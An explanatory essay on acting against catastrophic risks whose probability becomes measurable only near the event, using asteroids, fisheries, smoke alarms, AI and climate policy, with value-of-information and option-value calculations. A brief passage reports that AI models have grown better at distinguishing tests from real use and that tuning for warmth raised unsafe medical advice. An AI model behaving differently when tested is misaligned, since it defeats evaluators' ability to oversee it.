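# Deciding on catastrophic risks whose probability becomes knowable only near the event

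## What kinds of risk become measurable only near the event?

For some catastrophic risks, nobody can estimate the probability well until little time remains to prevent the harm. Astronomers who discover an asteroid often cannot tell at first whether it will strike the Earth years later. A fishery can yield normal catches until shortly before the stock collapses. Developers of a new technology often learn what it can do only after they have built it. People facing such a hazard can act on weak evidence, taking precautions that may prove needless, or wait for better evidence that may come too late. Ecologists, economists, planetary-defence planners and, more recently, AI researchers have all worked on this choice, mostly separately.

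The outcome depends on two durations. *Warning time* is the time from when evidence becomes good enough to act on until the event. *Response time* is the time from the decision to take a protective measure until the measure works. Evidence *arrives in time* when the warning time is at least as long as the response time.

In a house fire, the warning time runs from when the smoke alarm sounds until smoke, heat or toxic gas blocks the way out. The response time is what the household needs to wake, get up, fetch the children and reach the door. Fire engineers compare the two, which they call available and required safe egress time, and Cleary (2014), in *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance*, used the comparison to work out how sensitive alarms should be. Waking alone can take 30 seconds or more. In the small apartment that Cleary modelled, a person in the main bedroom had to walk 7.7 metres to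 the exit, while someone who first went back and forth between the bedrooms walked 55 metres.

People have less time to escape a house fire than they did in the 1970s. In 2004 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) burned furniture in real houses and found that people would have an average of three minutes to escape a flaming fire, compared with 17 minutes in the 1970s tests, according to NIST's *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)*. The foam in modern sofas and mattresses burns fast. Cleary looked at people who died in US home fires between 2007 and 2011 even though an alarm had operated. A third of them were trying to escape or rescue someone when they were fatally injured. For many of them, the warning presumably came too late.

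Defences against the same hazard can need different amounts of warning, so a warning can come early enough for one and too late for another. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compares defences against asteroids by the warning they need. Evacuation is possible at very short notice. Ramming the asteroid with a spacecraft requires years to decades of warning, and towing it with the gravitational pull of a spacecraft flying alongside usually requires decades. With earlier warning, a smaller push is enough to make the asteroid miss Earth, because the deflection has more time to grow.

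### Why the evidence comes late

An asteroid is already on a course that either meets the Earth or misses it, and only astronomers' knowledge of that course changes. After a short period of tracking, its possible positions on a distant date form a long thin strip. Richard Binzel, an MIT planetary scientist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Chance of Asteroid Strike in 2032 Drops Sharply After Record-Setting Rise*, compares the strip to a fettuccine noodle with the Earth underneath. The probability of impact is the fraction of the noodle that the Earth takes up. More tracking shortens the strip, so the probability rises while the Earth is still under it and drops to zero once the strip no longer covers the Earth. According to the European Space Agency's notice *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, impact probabilities often rise and then fall in this way, as 2024 YR4's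 did in early 2025.

Fish stocks, lakes and ice sheets can change little for years while pressure builds, then pass a threshold and shift abruptly. Better instruments help little if the thing they measure still looks normal. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock studied such a shift in a model of a lake fishery. By the time the damage is apparent, it is often too late to avert the shift, according to the summary in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), which calls waiting for evidence of harm "ill-advised". The lead time needed depends on the cause. Managers can restrict fishing quickly, but where building along the shore drove the shift, they would have had to start restoring habitat at least 45 years ahead, Environmental Research Web (2009) reported. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a threshold, which ecologists call critical slowing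 down. Even a reliable signal of this kind would come too late if it appeared 20 years ahead and the remedy took 45.

In a fishery, the data may also come from the fishing that depletes the stock. One explanation for the collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador is that assessors relied on the catch rates of commercial fleets. These rates can stay high while a stock shrinks, because crews go where the fish still are. This explanation is plausible but not settled, and *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) cautions that the available data do not validate every lesson people have drawn from the collapse.

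The risks of a new technology are also hard to measure early, because there is nothing to test until the technology, or something close to it, exists. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that harmful effects become evident only as people build the technology into products, deploy them and scale them up. General-purpose AI is a current example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, states that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

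Uncertainty about a model's risks remains even after the model is finished. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. In one experiment they cite, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing before release had not ruled out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

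Astronomers can observe an asteroid without bringing it closer, but when developers build an AI model to find out whether it is dangerous, the potentially dangerous model already exists by the time they can test it.

### How a probability should move

Whatever causes the delay, a coherent estimate must obey one rule along the way. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities that might replace it tomorrow, each weighted by its own likelihood. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the result for beliefs in general. If A is the catastrophe and x stands for whatever the next observation might show, then

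P(A) = Σ P(x) · P(A | x).

The intuition is simple enough. Someone who expects the estimate to be higher next week already has a reason to raise it now.

Take 1,000 asteroids, each with a 3% probability of impact, and suppose that three rounds of observation follow. Each round either clears an asteroid or makes it look worse:

```
1,000 asteroids at 3%
├── 700 fall to 0%
└── 300 rise to 10%
    ├── 240 fall to 0%
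    └── 60 rise to 50%
        ├── 30 fall to 0%
        └── 30 rise to 100% (impact)
```

Suppose 1,000 asteroids each have a 3% chance of impact, so 30 impacts are expected. If further observations rule out 700 of them and raise the other 300 to 10%, and later observations leave only 60 at 50%, the expected number of impacts is still 30. In the end, the estimate falls to zero for 970 asteroids and rises to certainty for 30. A 3% risk that falls to zero is therefore no sign that the 3% was a mistake.

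The rule is consistent with the tendency of impact probabilities to rise before they fall, as long as frequent small rises balance less frequent drops to zero. For example, if a 1% risk will next week be either 1.25% or zero, the chance of a rise must be four in five. The rule also allows the estimate to climb at every step for the 30 asteroids that do strike. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) gives the general result that when a hypothesis is true, belief in it rises on average with each new observation. Nobody can exploit that trend beforehand, because nobody yet knows which 30 asteroids will strike.

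The rule fixes the average but not the timing, which is the difficulty here. A companion result in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) can be used to measure how late the information arrives. It shows that the expected movement of a belief must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty, where movement is the squared change in the probability p and uncertainty is p(1 − p). The tree therefore starts with 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 of uncertainty. On average, the first round of observation removes 7% of this initial uncertainty, the middle round 41% and the last round 52%. A planner who must decide after the first round does so with an average of 93% of the uncertainty remaining.

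Researchers also use this equality to test real forecasters, since estimates that move more than the forecasters' learning warrants indicate overreaction. According to that paper's title, people tend to infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. When the weak signals come first, people may therefore overreact early and underreact once the evidence is strong.

### False alarms, misses and plain chance

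A space agency has to choose the branch of the tree at which to act. A *false alarm* is a warning with no event following, and a *miss* is an event with no warning before it. If the agency starts preparing at 10%, it will prepare 300 times, and 270 of those will be false alarms. If it waits for 50%, it will prepare 60 times, with 30 false alarms. If it waits for certainty, it will raise no false alarms, but its 30 correct warnings will come too late if a deflection mission takes longer than the time left after the last round.

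Smoke alarms can miss real fires and can also sound when there is no fire. According to NIST research quoted by the firefighters' union IAFF, ionization alarms, one of the two common types, sometimes fail to sound in a smouldering fire even when smoke has filled the room; photoelectric alarms detected such fires 30 minutes earlier on average. Making every alarm more sensitive would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms during cooking, and NIST warns that frustrated owners then disable or ignore their alarms. The newer American standards therefore require an alarm to detect burning foam and to stay silent while two frozen hamburger patties broil. When NIST tested a group of older alarms against these standards in 2016, none passed every test. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, while making an old one more sensitive mostly trades misses for false alarms.

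Waiting can improve a decision only when the uncertainty comes from ignorance that time will remove. Uncertainty about the asteroid is almost entirely of this kind. With a fair coin toss, however, the probability stays at one half until the coin lands, no matter how much anyone studies the coin beforehand. Most hazards involve both ignorance and chance. Tests might in principle establish whether an AI model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but tests before release cannot establish whether someone with the intent and the materials will try, because that is partly chance. If the best obtainable evidence would move a 3% risk to either 1% or 5%, with equal odds, a decision-maker who waits for 0% or 100% will have to wait until the event happens or fails to happen.

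### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the technological version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once people can see the need, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). Change becomes harder because the technology gets entrenched. By the time anyone discovers the harm, it is part of the economic and social fabric, according to a passage in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

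An entrenching technology is a worse case than an asteroid. As an asteroid approaches, the warning time shrinks, but the time needed to build a deflection mission stays about the same. As a technology becomes entrenched, the time needed to respond also grows, so the evidence has to arrive earlier to leave enough time to act.

Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma but engage little with the rest of his argument, which is largely about remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and managing entrenchment before it sets in. For instance, a system of many small units leaves more choices open than a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Most of this advice aims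 to shorten the response time, because discovering a mistake late does less harm if people can correct it quickly and easily. Genus and Stirling also find in Collingridge's work a reason to doubt that early ignorance is ever total. Experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the particular technology.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". They write that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge" and hard to judge when it does. Governments that act too soon may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks".

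The word "entrenching" adds to Collingridge's 1980 dilemma the point that a premature rule, like a technology, can become hard to change. Under some current rules, for example, the amount of computing power used to train a model determines whether it needs stricter risk management. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers, which may weaken such thresholds. Acting early is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice, although a poor rule that legislators can repeal is a smaller loss than the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which no one can recall.

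The fast pace of AI development worsens both sides of this dilemma. In the year before the report, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. But some of the delay in getting evidence arises because developers don't share much of what they know about safety problems found in development and results on internal tests. Governments lose warning time as a result, and disclosure rules could recover some of it without new measurements.

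## What is evidence worth if it may arrive too late to use?

The decision theorist Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on evidence in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In his example, a construction company is bidding for a contract without knowing the lowest competing bid, and a clairvoyant offers to reveal it. The company should pay at most the difference between the profit it expects if it learns that bid first and the profit it expects if it doesn't. More generally, the *value of information* is the gain in expected outcome from seeing a piece of evidence before choosing.

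Perfect evidence always reveals the truth. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, write its value as

value of perfect information = Σ P(s) · max u(a, s) − max Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world, u(a, s) is the outcome of taking action a in state s, and "max" means picking the best action. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, a single action has to serve for every state. For an imperfect observation x, such as a test result that may be wrong, the same comparison gives

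value of imperfect information = Σ P(x) · max E[u(a, s) | x] − max E[u(a, s)]

where E[u(a, s) | x] is the average outcome of an action once the decision-maker has taken x into account. Imperfect evidence is never worth more than perfect evidence. Before anyone counts the cost of getting it, its value is also never negative, provided that people update correctly and are free to ignore it, according to *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026).

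### Evidence that changes no choice

Suppose an agency faces a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion, and can prevent it for $20 million. Without more evidence, the agency should act, because never acting would cost $50 million on average. With perfect evidence, it would pay for prevention only in the 5% of cases where the catastrophe was coming, so it would spend $1 million on average. The evidence is therefore worth $19 million, the average amount it saves on needless prevention.

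Now suppose a study will move the estimate to either 3% or 7%. The expected loss would then be 30 or 70. Prevention costs 20, so it is the better choice either way, and the study has no value for this decision. Evidence can change what the agency does only if it could bring the probability below 2%, where the expected loss equals the cost of prevention, and if it arrives while there is still time to start prevention.

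How much uncertainty evidence removes is therefore a poor guide to its value. The table compares the uncertainty each round removes with the round's value per asteroid for the tree of 1,000 asteroids in the previous section, assuming that an impact causes a loss of 1,000 and every round arrives in time.

| Round | Uncertainty removed | Value if prevention costs 20 | Value if prevention costs 400 |
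|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 14 | 0 |
| Middle | 41% | 4.8 | 6 |
| Last | 52% | 0.6 | 12 |

When prevention is cheap, the first round is worth the most because it clears 700 asteroids that the agency would otherwise have paid to deflect. When prevention costs 400, the agency should act only if the probability of impact is above 40%. No asteroid is above 10% after the first round, so that round doesn't change the agency's decision, and two thirds of the value comes from the last round. Expensive measures therefore depend most on late evidence, which is also the most likely to arrive after the deadline.

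### How likely must timely evidence be?

Return to the 5% catastrophe and let the evidence be perfect, but let it arrive in time only with probability *q*. Prevention costs 20 whether the agency starts now or later, and works if it starts in time. The agency does not know when its last chance to act will pass. Its average costs are:

- Acting now: 20
- Never acting: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
- Waiting for the evidence: q × 0.05 × 20 + (1 − q) × 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 − 49q

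Waiting beats acting now if 50 − 49*q* is less than 20, so *q*, the chance that the evidence arrives in time, must exceed 30/49, or about 61%. Below that, the evidence is worth nothing, because the agency does better to act without it. At *q* = 80% the evidence is worth 9.2, and at 60% it is worth zero. Multiplying the 19 that perfect evidence is worth by the chance of timely arrival would wrongly give 11.4 at 60%.

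The general rule follows in the same way. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of prevention. Waiting costs pL − qp(L − C) on average. Where pL exceeds C, waiting wins if

q > (pL − C) / (p(L − C)).

When pL is less than C, prevention is not yet worth its cost, so the agency loses nothing by waiting for evidence, however unlikely that evidence is to arrive in time.

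If the probability is 2.5% instead of 5%, the bar falls from about 61% to about 20%. At 10%, it rises to about 82%. A larger risk demands more reliable timing because it changes what waiting can save and lose. Waiting saves the cost of prevention when no catastrophe was coming, which is worth (1 − p)C on average. If the evidence is late, waiting loses p(L − C) on average. At 2.5% these amounts are 19.5 and 24.5, so the agency can tolerate a large chance of lateness. At 10% they are 18 and 98. As the risk grows, the agency is less likely to save money by waiting and more likely to suffer the catastrophe if the evidence is late. A larger loss also raises the bar, to 96% if the 5% catastrophe would cost 10,000.

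Much of this depends on the agency not knowing its deadline. If it knows the last safe day, it can wait until then and pay for prevention only if no evidence has arrived. Its average cost is then *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 20, or 20 − 19*q*, which is never more than the 20 it would pay to act now. Even if *q* is only 30%, knowing the deadline saves the agency 5.7 on average compared with acting now, although the deadline is no evidence of whether the catastrophe will happen. A space agency that knows the impact date and how long a mission takes is close to this position. A fishery manager can't use this strategy without knowing where the threshold for collapse lies.

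### Buying speed

An agency can also raise *q*, the probability that the evidence arrives in time, by preparing to act faster. Suppose the warning time is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years and prevention takes seven. Then *q* is 0.3 and waiting costs 35.3. If the agency designs the equipment and settles the legal questions beforehand, it might cut the response time to two years, which would raise *q* to 0.8 and lower the cost of waiting to 10.8.

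Preparing and then waiting beats acting now only if the preparation costs less than 20 − 10.8 = 9.2, since acting now costs 20 and waiting with preparation costs 10.8. Preparation lowers the cost of waiting by 35.3 − 10.8 = 24.5, but this overstates its value because an unprepared agency would act now rather than wait.

Partial preparation may be worth nothing. If the agency cuts the response time only to four years, *q* rises to 0.6 and waiting costs 20.6, which is still more than acting now. Preparation can still be worthwhile when a risk is too small to justify prevention. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is only 10, so prevention at 20 isn't worth buying. The agency would wait anyway, so every year cut from the response time has value because it improves the chance of using what the agency learns. Cutting the response time from seven years to two is worth 4.9.

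Getting evidence five years sooner, for example with a better telescope, would have the same effect as shortening the response by five years. The warning time would then range from five to fifteen years, and *q* would again be 0.8 with a seven-year response. The agency should buy whichever is cheaper. If it buys both, the evidence is certain to arrive in time, and the two together are worth 19. That is the value of perfect information, the most that extra speed or evidence can be worth in this example.

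Sometimes people have to move towards an option to find out what it is worth. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) models an animal or robot choosing between a known reward in one place and an uncertain reward in another. When measurements improve as it gets closer, the best policy is sometimes to start towards the uncertain reward even though it currently looks like the worse choice. The drawback is a longer trip back to the known reward if the uncertain one turns out to be worse.

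### Imperfect signals, rising costs and partial measures

Real evidence can be wrong as well as late. Suppose the agency's test detects 90% of coming catastrophes and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. The cost of waiting becomes 50 − 42.2*q*, and the minimum *q* at which waiting is the better choice rises from 61% to 71%. Although misses are much rarer than false alarms here, they cause most of the extra cost because each one leads to a loss of 1,000. If the test detected only 60% of coming catastrophes, it would be worthless even if free and always on time. An all-clear would leave the probability at 2.3%, still above the 2% at which prevention is worthwhile, so the agency would act whatever the result.

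Waiting can still be the better choice when prevention will cost much more later. If prevention costs 200 after the evidence arrives instead of 20 now, the required chance that the evidence comes in time rises only to 75%, because the agency pays the higher price in just 5% of cases. Once the later price reaches 400, twenty times the present one, waiting has no advantage even if the evidence is certain to come in time.

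Waiting is harder to justify if delay makes prevention less effective. If prevention after the evidence arrives still costs 20 but works only 80% of the time, the bar rises to 77%, slightly higher than after the tenfold increase in price. Managers face this problem when they decide whether to take the last wild population of a species into captivity. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* (2022) explains that waiting lets them learn how fast the population is declining and gives protection in the wild another chance to work. Waiting also risks a further decline, which would leave fewer animals to breed from. Capturing the animals makes it harder to change course, and the next section discusses this irreversibility.

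The agency can also take a partial measure now and wait for evidence before deciding on full prevention. Suppose a stopgap costs 5 and halves the damage if the catastrophe strikes, while full prevention remains available for 20. Using the stopgap and waiting has an expected cost of 30 − 24*q*. If *q* is below 42%, the agency should still act fully now, and if *q* is above 80%, it should wait without the stopgap. In between, the stopgap combined with waiting is best. If no evidence were to follow, the stopgap would have an expected cost of 30, more than the 20 for full prevention.

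A partial measure can also compete for money with the remedy it is meant to buy time for. *Large-Scale Range Collapse of Hawaiian Forest Birds under Climate Change* (2015) describes conservationists who need "buying-time actions" to keep species alive while they develop long-term solutions such as releasing sterile mosquitoes. The longer development takes, the more species need these actions and the less money remains for development. If a stopgap uses up the agency's budget for full prevention, it may lower *q*, and its full cost is then more than 5.

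### When to stop looking

So far the agency has waited for one piece of evidence, but evidence more often comes in a series, and after each observation people must decide whether to look again. The mathematics of this choice is called optimal stopping. Ecologists, for example, have used the value of perfect information to work out when to switch from monitoring to acting, according to *Using social values in the prioritization of research* (2021).

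The simplest safe rule is to stop once another observation would cost more than perfect information is worth. Fletcher and Stevenson apply it to patent examiners and medical reviewers reading through search results. They also propose a stricter rule, which caps the value of the next document at the value of perfect information multiplied by the chance that the document is relevant. This stricter rule can badly undervalue tests for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and a test detects half of the real cases with no false alarms. The test will be positive 0.5% of the time, and each positive result saves 980, so the test is worth 4.9. The stricter rule would value it at no more than 0.05. It discounts for rarity twice, because the value of perfect information already reflects how unlikely the catastrophe is.

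Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how many observations can be worth waiting for. If each measurement has the same random error, with standard deviation σ, then after *j* measurements the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1)).

In their example σ is 0.5, so the second measurement adds at most 0.14 and the ninth at most 0.024. Waiting for a measurement carries a penalty of 0.05, and someone who commits at once may still face a penalty of up to 0.025 to reach the reward. The difference is at least 0.025, so waiting is never justified after eight measurements. In their simulations, delay was most often optimal when the options were hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting was small.

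That limit depends on all measurements being equally good. When the best evidence comes last, a planner who asks only whether the next observation is worth its delay can stop too early. In the asteroid table, when prevention costs 400, the first round alone is worth nothing, but the whole series is worth 18. The usual solution is to work backwards from the last observation. If the probability of impact is 50% after the middle round, the agency should, under the waiting rule, wait for the last round if the chance of it arriving in time exceeds 33% at a prevention cost of 400, or 98% at a cost of 20. Once the planner knows the best choice at this point, they can calculate the value of reaching it and use that to decide whether to wait at the round before.

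Evidence can also become outdated. *PROSE* (2026) examines devices that test a neighbouring device before exchanging machine-learning models with it, when either may move out of range. More tests reduce uncertainty at first, but older results become less reliable and the neighbour becomes less likely to still be in range. The value a device can obtain is therefore highest at some intermediate time, well before its uncertainty is lowest.

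It is hard to measure how often gathering evidence first is the best choice, because real records cover only what happened after the action someone took. *Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) simulates a chemical plant in which a group of sensor readings has stopped changing. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. Tracing the link takes two minutes and nearly always identifies the fault, but the plant may be drifting towards an emergency shutdown, and the operator doesn't know when it would happen. Where either fault was possible, gathering evidence first was the best choice in 15.5% of decisions. The share rose to 33.1% in a set of harder cases with no backup channel. Where there was a backup channel, it was only 12.5%, perhaps because an easy stopgap limits the harm from a wrong repair.

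Although two minutes is very short compared with the repair times, acting or waiting was still the best choice in most of these decisions. In the harder cases, always acting first was 6.35 points worse per decision than the best available choice, and always investigating first was 3.40 points worse. A rule that Ruzbahani trained on the simulated decisions reduced the gap to 1.95 points.

When Ruzbahani scored the same choices with the true cause already known, gathering evidence was best in under 2% of the cases where either fault was possible. To someone who already knows that the link had failed, the two minutes spent tracing the fault look like nothing but lost time. People reviewing a disaster afterwards are in much the same position, and can easily mistake sensible evidence-gathering for dithering.

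In some problems, time passing without a crisis is evidence. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2016) models a decision-maker, such as a hospital doctor, who must predict a crisis before it happens. The model assigns separate penalties to misses, false alarms, delay, each test and a deadline missed because the crisis came first. As long as nothing happens, the estimated danger gradually falls between tests. Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of striking and, if it does strike, an even chance of having done so by now. Surviving until now lowers the 5% to about 2.6%. For the agency, that would lower the threshold for waiting from 61% to about 22%.

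Alaa and van der Schaar also conclude that the estimate falls even when averaged over all outcomes, which they call "leaning towards denial". This conflicts with the martingale rule in the previous section, and their derivation appears to contain an error. In the example, the estimate has a 2.5% chance of jumping to 100% because the crisis happens and a 97.5% chance of falling to 2.6%, so its average is still 5%. Survivors do see the estimate fall, but the fall is justified only if the hazard could already have struck. Ten years without an impact, for example, should not lower the estimated risk from an asteroid that could arrive only in the eleventh.

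Alaa and van der Schaar find that the decision-maker can set the date of the next test as soon as the last result is in, because the drift between tests is predictable. That date balances what the test might reveal against the chance that the crisis comes first. Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, reaches a similar result for hazards that can appear and disappear. Old evidence loses its value as the world changes, and the best policy eventually either checks at regular intervals or stops checking. Which is best can depend on the decision-maker's initial beliefs. In what Barilla calls a learning trap, someone with very uncertain beliefs never finds the first check worthwhile, while someone with the same costs but better initial information would keep checking forever.

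## Does the prospect of learning more argue for waiting or for caution?

In the previous section, waiting could be the better choice because an agency could not recover money it spent on prevention. Environmental economists started from the opposite problem, in which nobody can undo the harm. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, and Claude Henry studied the same kind of decision that year. They found that if development is permanent and people will later learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it wild has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits. This is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, and many economists call it *option value*.

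### A wetland and a sea wall

Suppose a town could drain a wetland and earn 10 in each of two periods. Left alone, the wetland is worth 6 in the first period. In the second, it has a one in four chance of turning out to protect the water supply, which would make it worth 32. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

An ordinary analysis replaces the unknown value with its average, 8. Draining the wetland at once then yields 20, draining it after one period yields 16, and keeping it throughout yields 14, so the town should drain it now. But if the town will learn the wetland's true value before the second period, it can keep the wetland until then and drain it only if it proves worthless. That yields 6 + ¼ × 32 + ¾ × 10 = 21.5, which beats 20. The option value is the 5.5 difference between this 21.5 and the 16 that the ordinary analysis gives for keeping the wetland for one period.

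The result depends on draining being permanent. If the town could restore the wetland for free, it should drain first and decide again later, for a total of 25.5. Even if draining is permanent, option value isn't always enough to justify keeping the wetland. If the wetland were worth only 4 in the first period, keeping it would yield 19.5 and the town should still drain it.

Now suppose the town is deciding whether to build a sea wall for 60. Without it, floods will cost 10 in the first period and, with equal odds, either 120 or nothing in the second. Building now costs 60 and never building costs 70 on average, so building now is the better choice in an ordinary analysis. If the town will learn which future it faces, it can wait and build only if needed, at an average cost of 10 + ½ × 60 = 40. Because the wall is permanent, the option value comes from waiting. If the town could sell an unneeded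 wall for what it paid, it should build now, at an average cost of 30.

Economists who study investment call this second argument real-options theory. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized it in a 1994 book, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how it relates to the older idea from conservation. The OECD notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible, so acting and waiting can each have an option value. In the sea wall example, waiting is best only if first-period floods cost less than 30.

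One test covers both examples. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018), which builds on work by Jones and Ostroy in 1984, compares what the later information would be worth after each possible first step. If consuming or polluting more now would make the information worth less, the prospect of getting it argues for consuming or polluting less. In the wetland example, the information is worth 5.5 if the town has kept the wetland and nothing if the town has drained it. In the wall example, the information is worth 30 if the town has waited to build and nothing if it has already built. The prospect of learning favours whichever first step leaves people able to use what they learn, which is a precaution in the wetland example and a delay in the wall example.

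### Which irreversibility matters more for the climate?

Climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, and a country that closes its coal plants cannot recover their value if warming turns out to be mild.

Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, model a government that can pay a one-off cost to cut its emissions permanently. The damage done by each unit of pollution is either growing or shrinking on average, and the government has to infer which from noisy observations. It should act once its confidence that damage is growing passes a certain level, which rises as evidence accumulates over time. More noise delays action on average, as real-options theory would suggest, while steeper possible trends bring it forward.

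Charles Kolstad observed in a 1996 paper that someone who invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get rid of the investment. He modeled this as a rule that emission controls can't be smaller in the next period than in this one. Under that rule, the prospect of learning no longer justifies extra precaution, according to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000).

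In most climate models, emissions are irreversible because a country can't emit less than zero to take back what it has already emitted. In 1997, Alistair and David Ulph found that, in what they called a textbook model of global warming, this irreversibility need not be a reason for caution, and in some situations is a reason to emit more today.

Part of the reason is that a limit only matters to people who might reach it. Suppose a country emits 10 today and would cut to 4 after bad news, or to 3 if it had emitted 12 today. It never wants to go below zero, so its emissions today close off no option, though they do make the later cut more painful. Whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to emit less today then depends on how people weigh a possible sacrifice later against a certain one now.

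### What Gollier, Jullien and Treich proved

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich gave the principle a precise economic reading by comparing two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects better scientific evidence later. If the principle is sound, the society that expects better evidence should take at least as much precaution now as the other.

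In their model, a society consumes a good that may prove toxic. It chooses consumption c₁ now and c₂ later to maximise

u(c₁) + E[ max E[ v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | evidence ] ]

where u and v are the utility of consumption now and later, x is the unknown damage per unit, and δ is the share of today's consumption that remains toxic. The evidence about x comes between the two choices. The answer depends on two properties of v:

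- absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, which measures how strongly people dislike risk;
- absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier.

Better evidence makes it optimal to consume less today if and only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion (P ≥ 2A) at every level of consumption. If prudence is always less than twice risk aversion, better evidence makes it optimal to consume more today.

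The rule is exact if the risk is small or if the damage can take only two values. It also holds for HARA utility functions, a standard family in which risk tolerance changes linearly with consumption. For any other utility function, Gollier and colleagues show that better evidence can call for either less consumption or more, depending on the case.

For the most common utility functions, the condition requires relative risk aversion (γ) to be at most 1. Someone whose γ is exactly 1 is indifferent to a fair coin toss that would double or halve their wealth. People who would refuse that bet have a γ above 1, so in this model the prospect of better evidence should make them consume more now.

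A short calculation shows why. Let *w* be what society has left for the second period. With power utility, expected utility in that period is (mw)^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where *m* measures how well society can use what it has left. Better evidence raises *m*, much as a higher interest rate would. An extra unit saved today is worth m^(1−γ) · w^(−γ). If evidence raises *m* by 10%, that unit becomes about 5% more valuable when γ is 0.5, and about 9% less valuable when γ is 2. In the second case, society expects to use its resources so well later that it has less reason to save them now.

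In a numerical example by Gollier and colleagues with γ at 0.5, replacing useless evidence with the best evidence they tried cut today's optimal consumption from 10 to 4. When they added irreversibility, by assuming that society cannot reduce the toxic stock faster than it decays, optimal consumption fell below 2. They proved that irreversibility always reinforces caution in this way if prudence is at least twice risk aversion and the risk or the utility function is one of the types above. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, and better evidence sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it.

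This is limited support for the precautionary principle. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares by risk aversion alone would require a γ of around 30. De Lara also concludes that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees a precautionary response to every kind of evidence. But the theorem concerns only the effect of expecting better evidence, so a society with a γ of 2 may still have excellent reasons for strict precautions, such as a large expected loss.

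Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, list another possible justification for the precautionary principle, that people may dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. They also warn that politicians and interest groups can misuse the principle, for example to justify protectionism.

### Learning where the danger starts

This section has so far considered evidence that comes from outside, such as a scientific result. When the threshold is unknown, people also learn by going further and seeing whether anything happens.

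*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) models a policymaker who knows that some level of warming may permanently change how the climate works, but doesn't know which level. The policymaker treats every temperature the world has already reached as safe. Emissions do more expected harm in this model because they raise the chance of crossing the threshold and can do more damage once it is crossed. Possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Aversion to unknown probabilities raises the tax slightly further.

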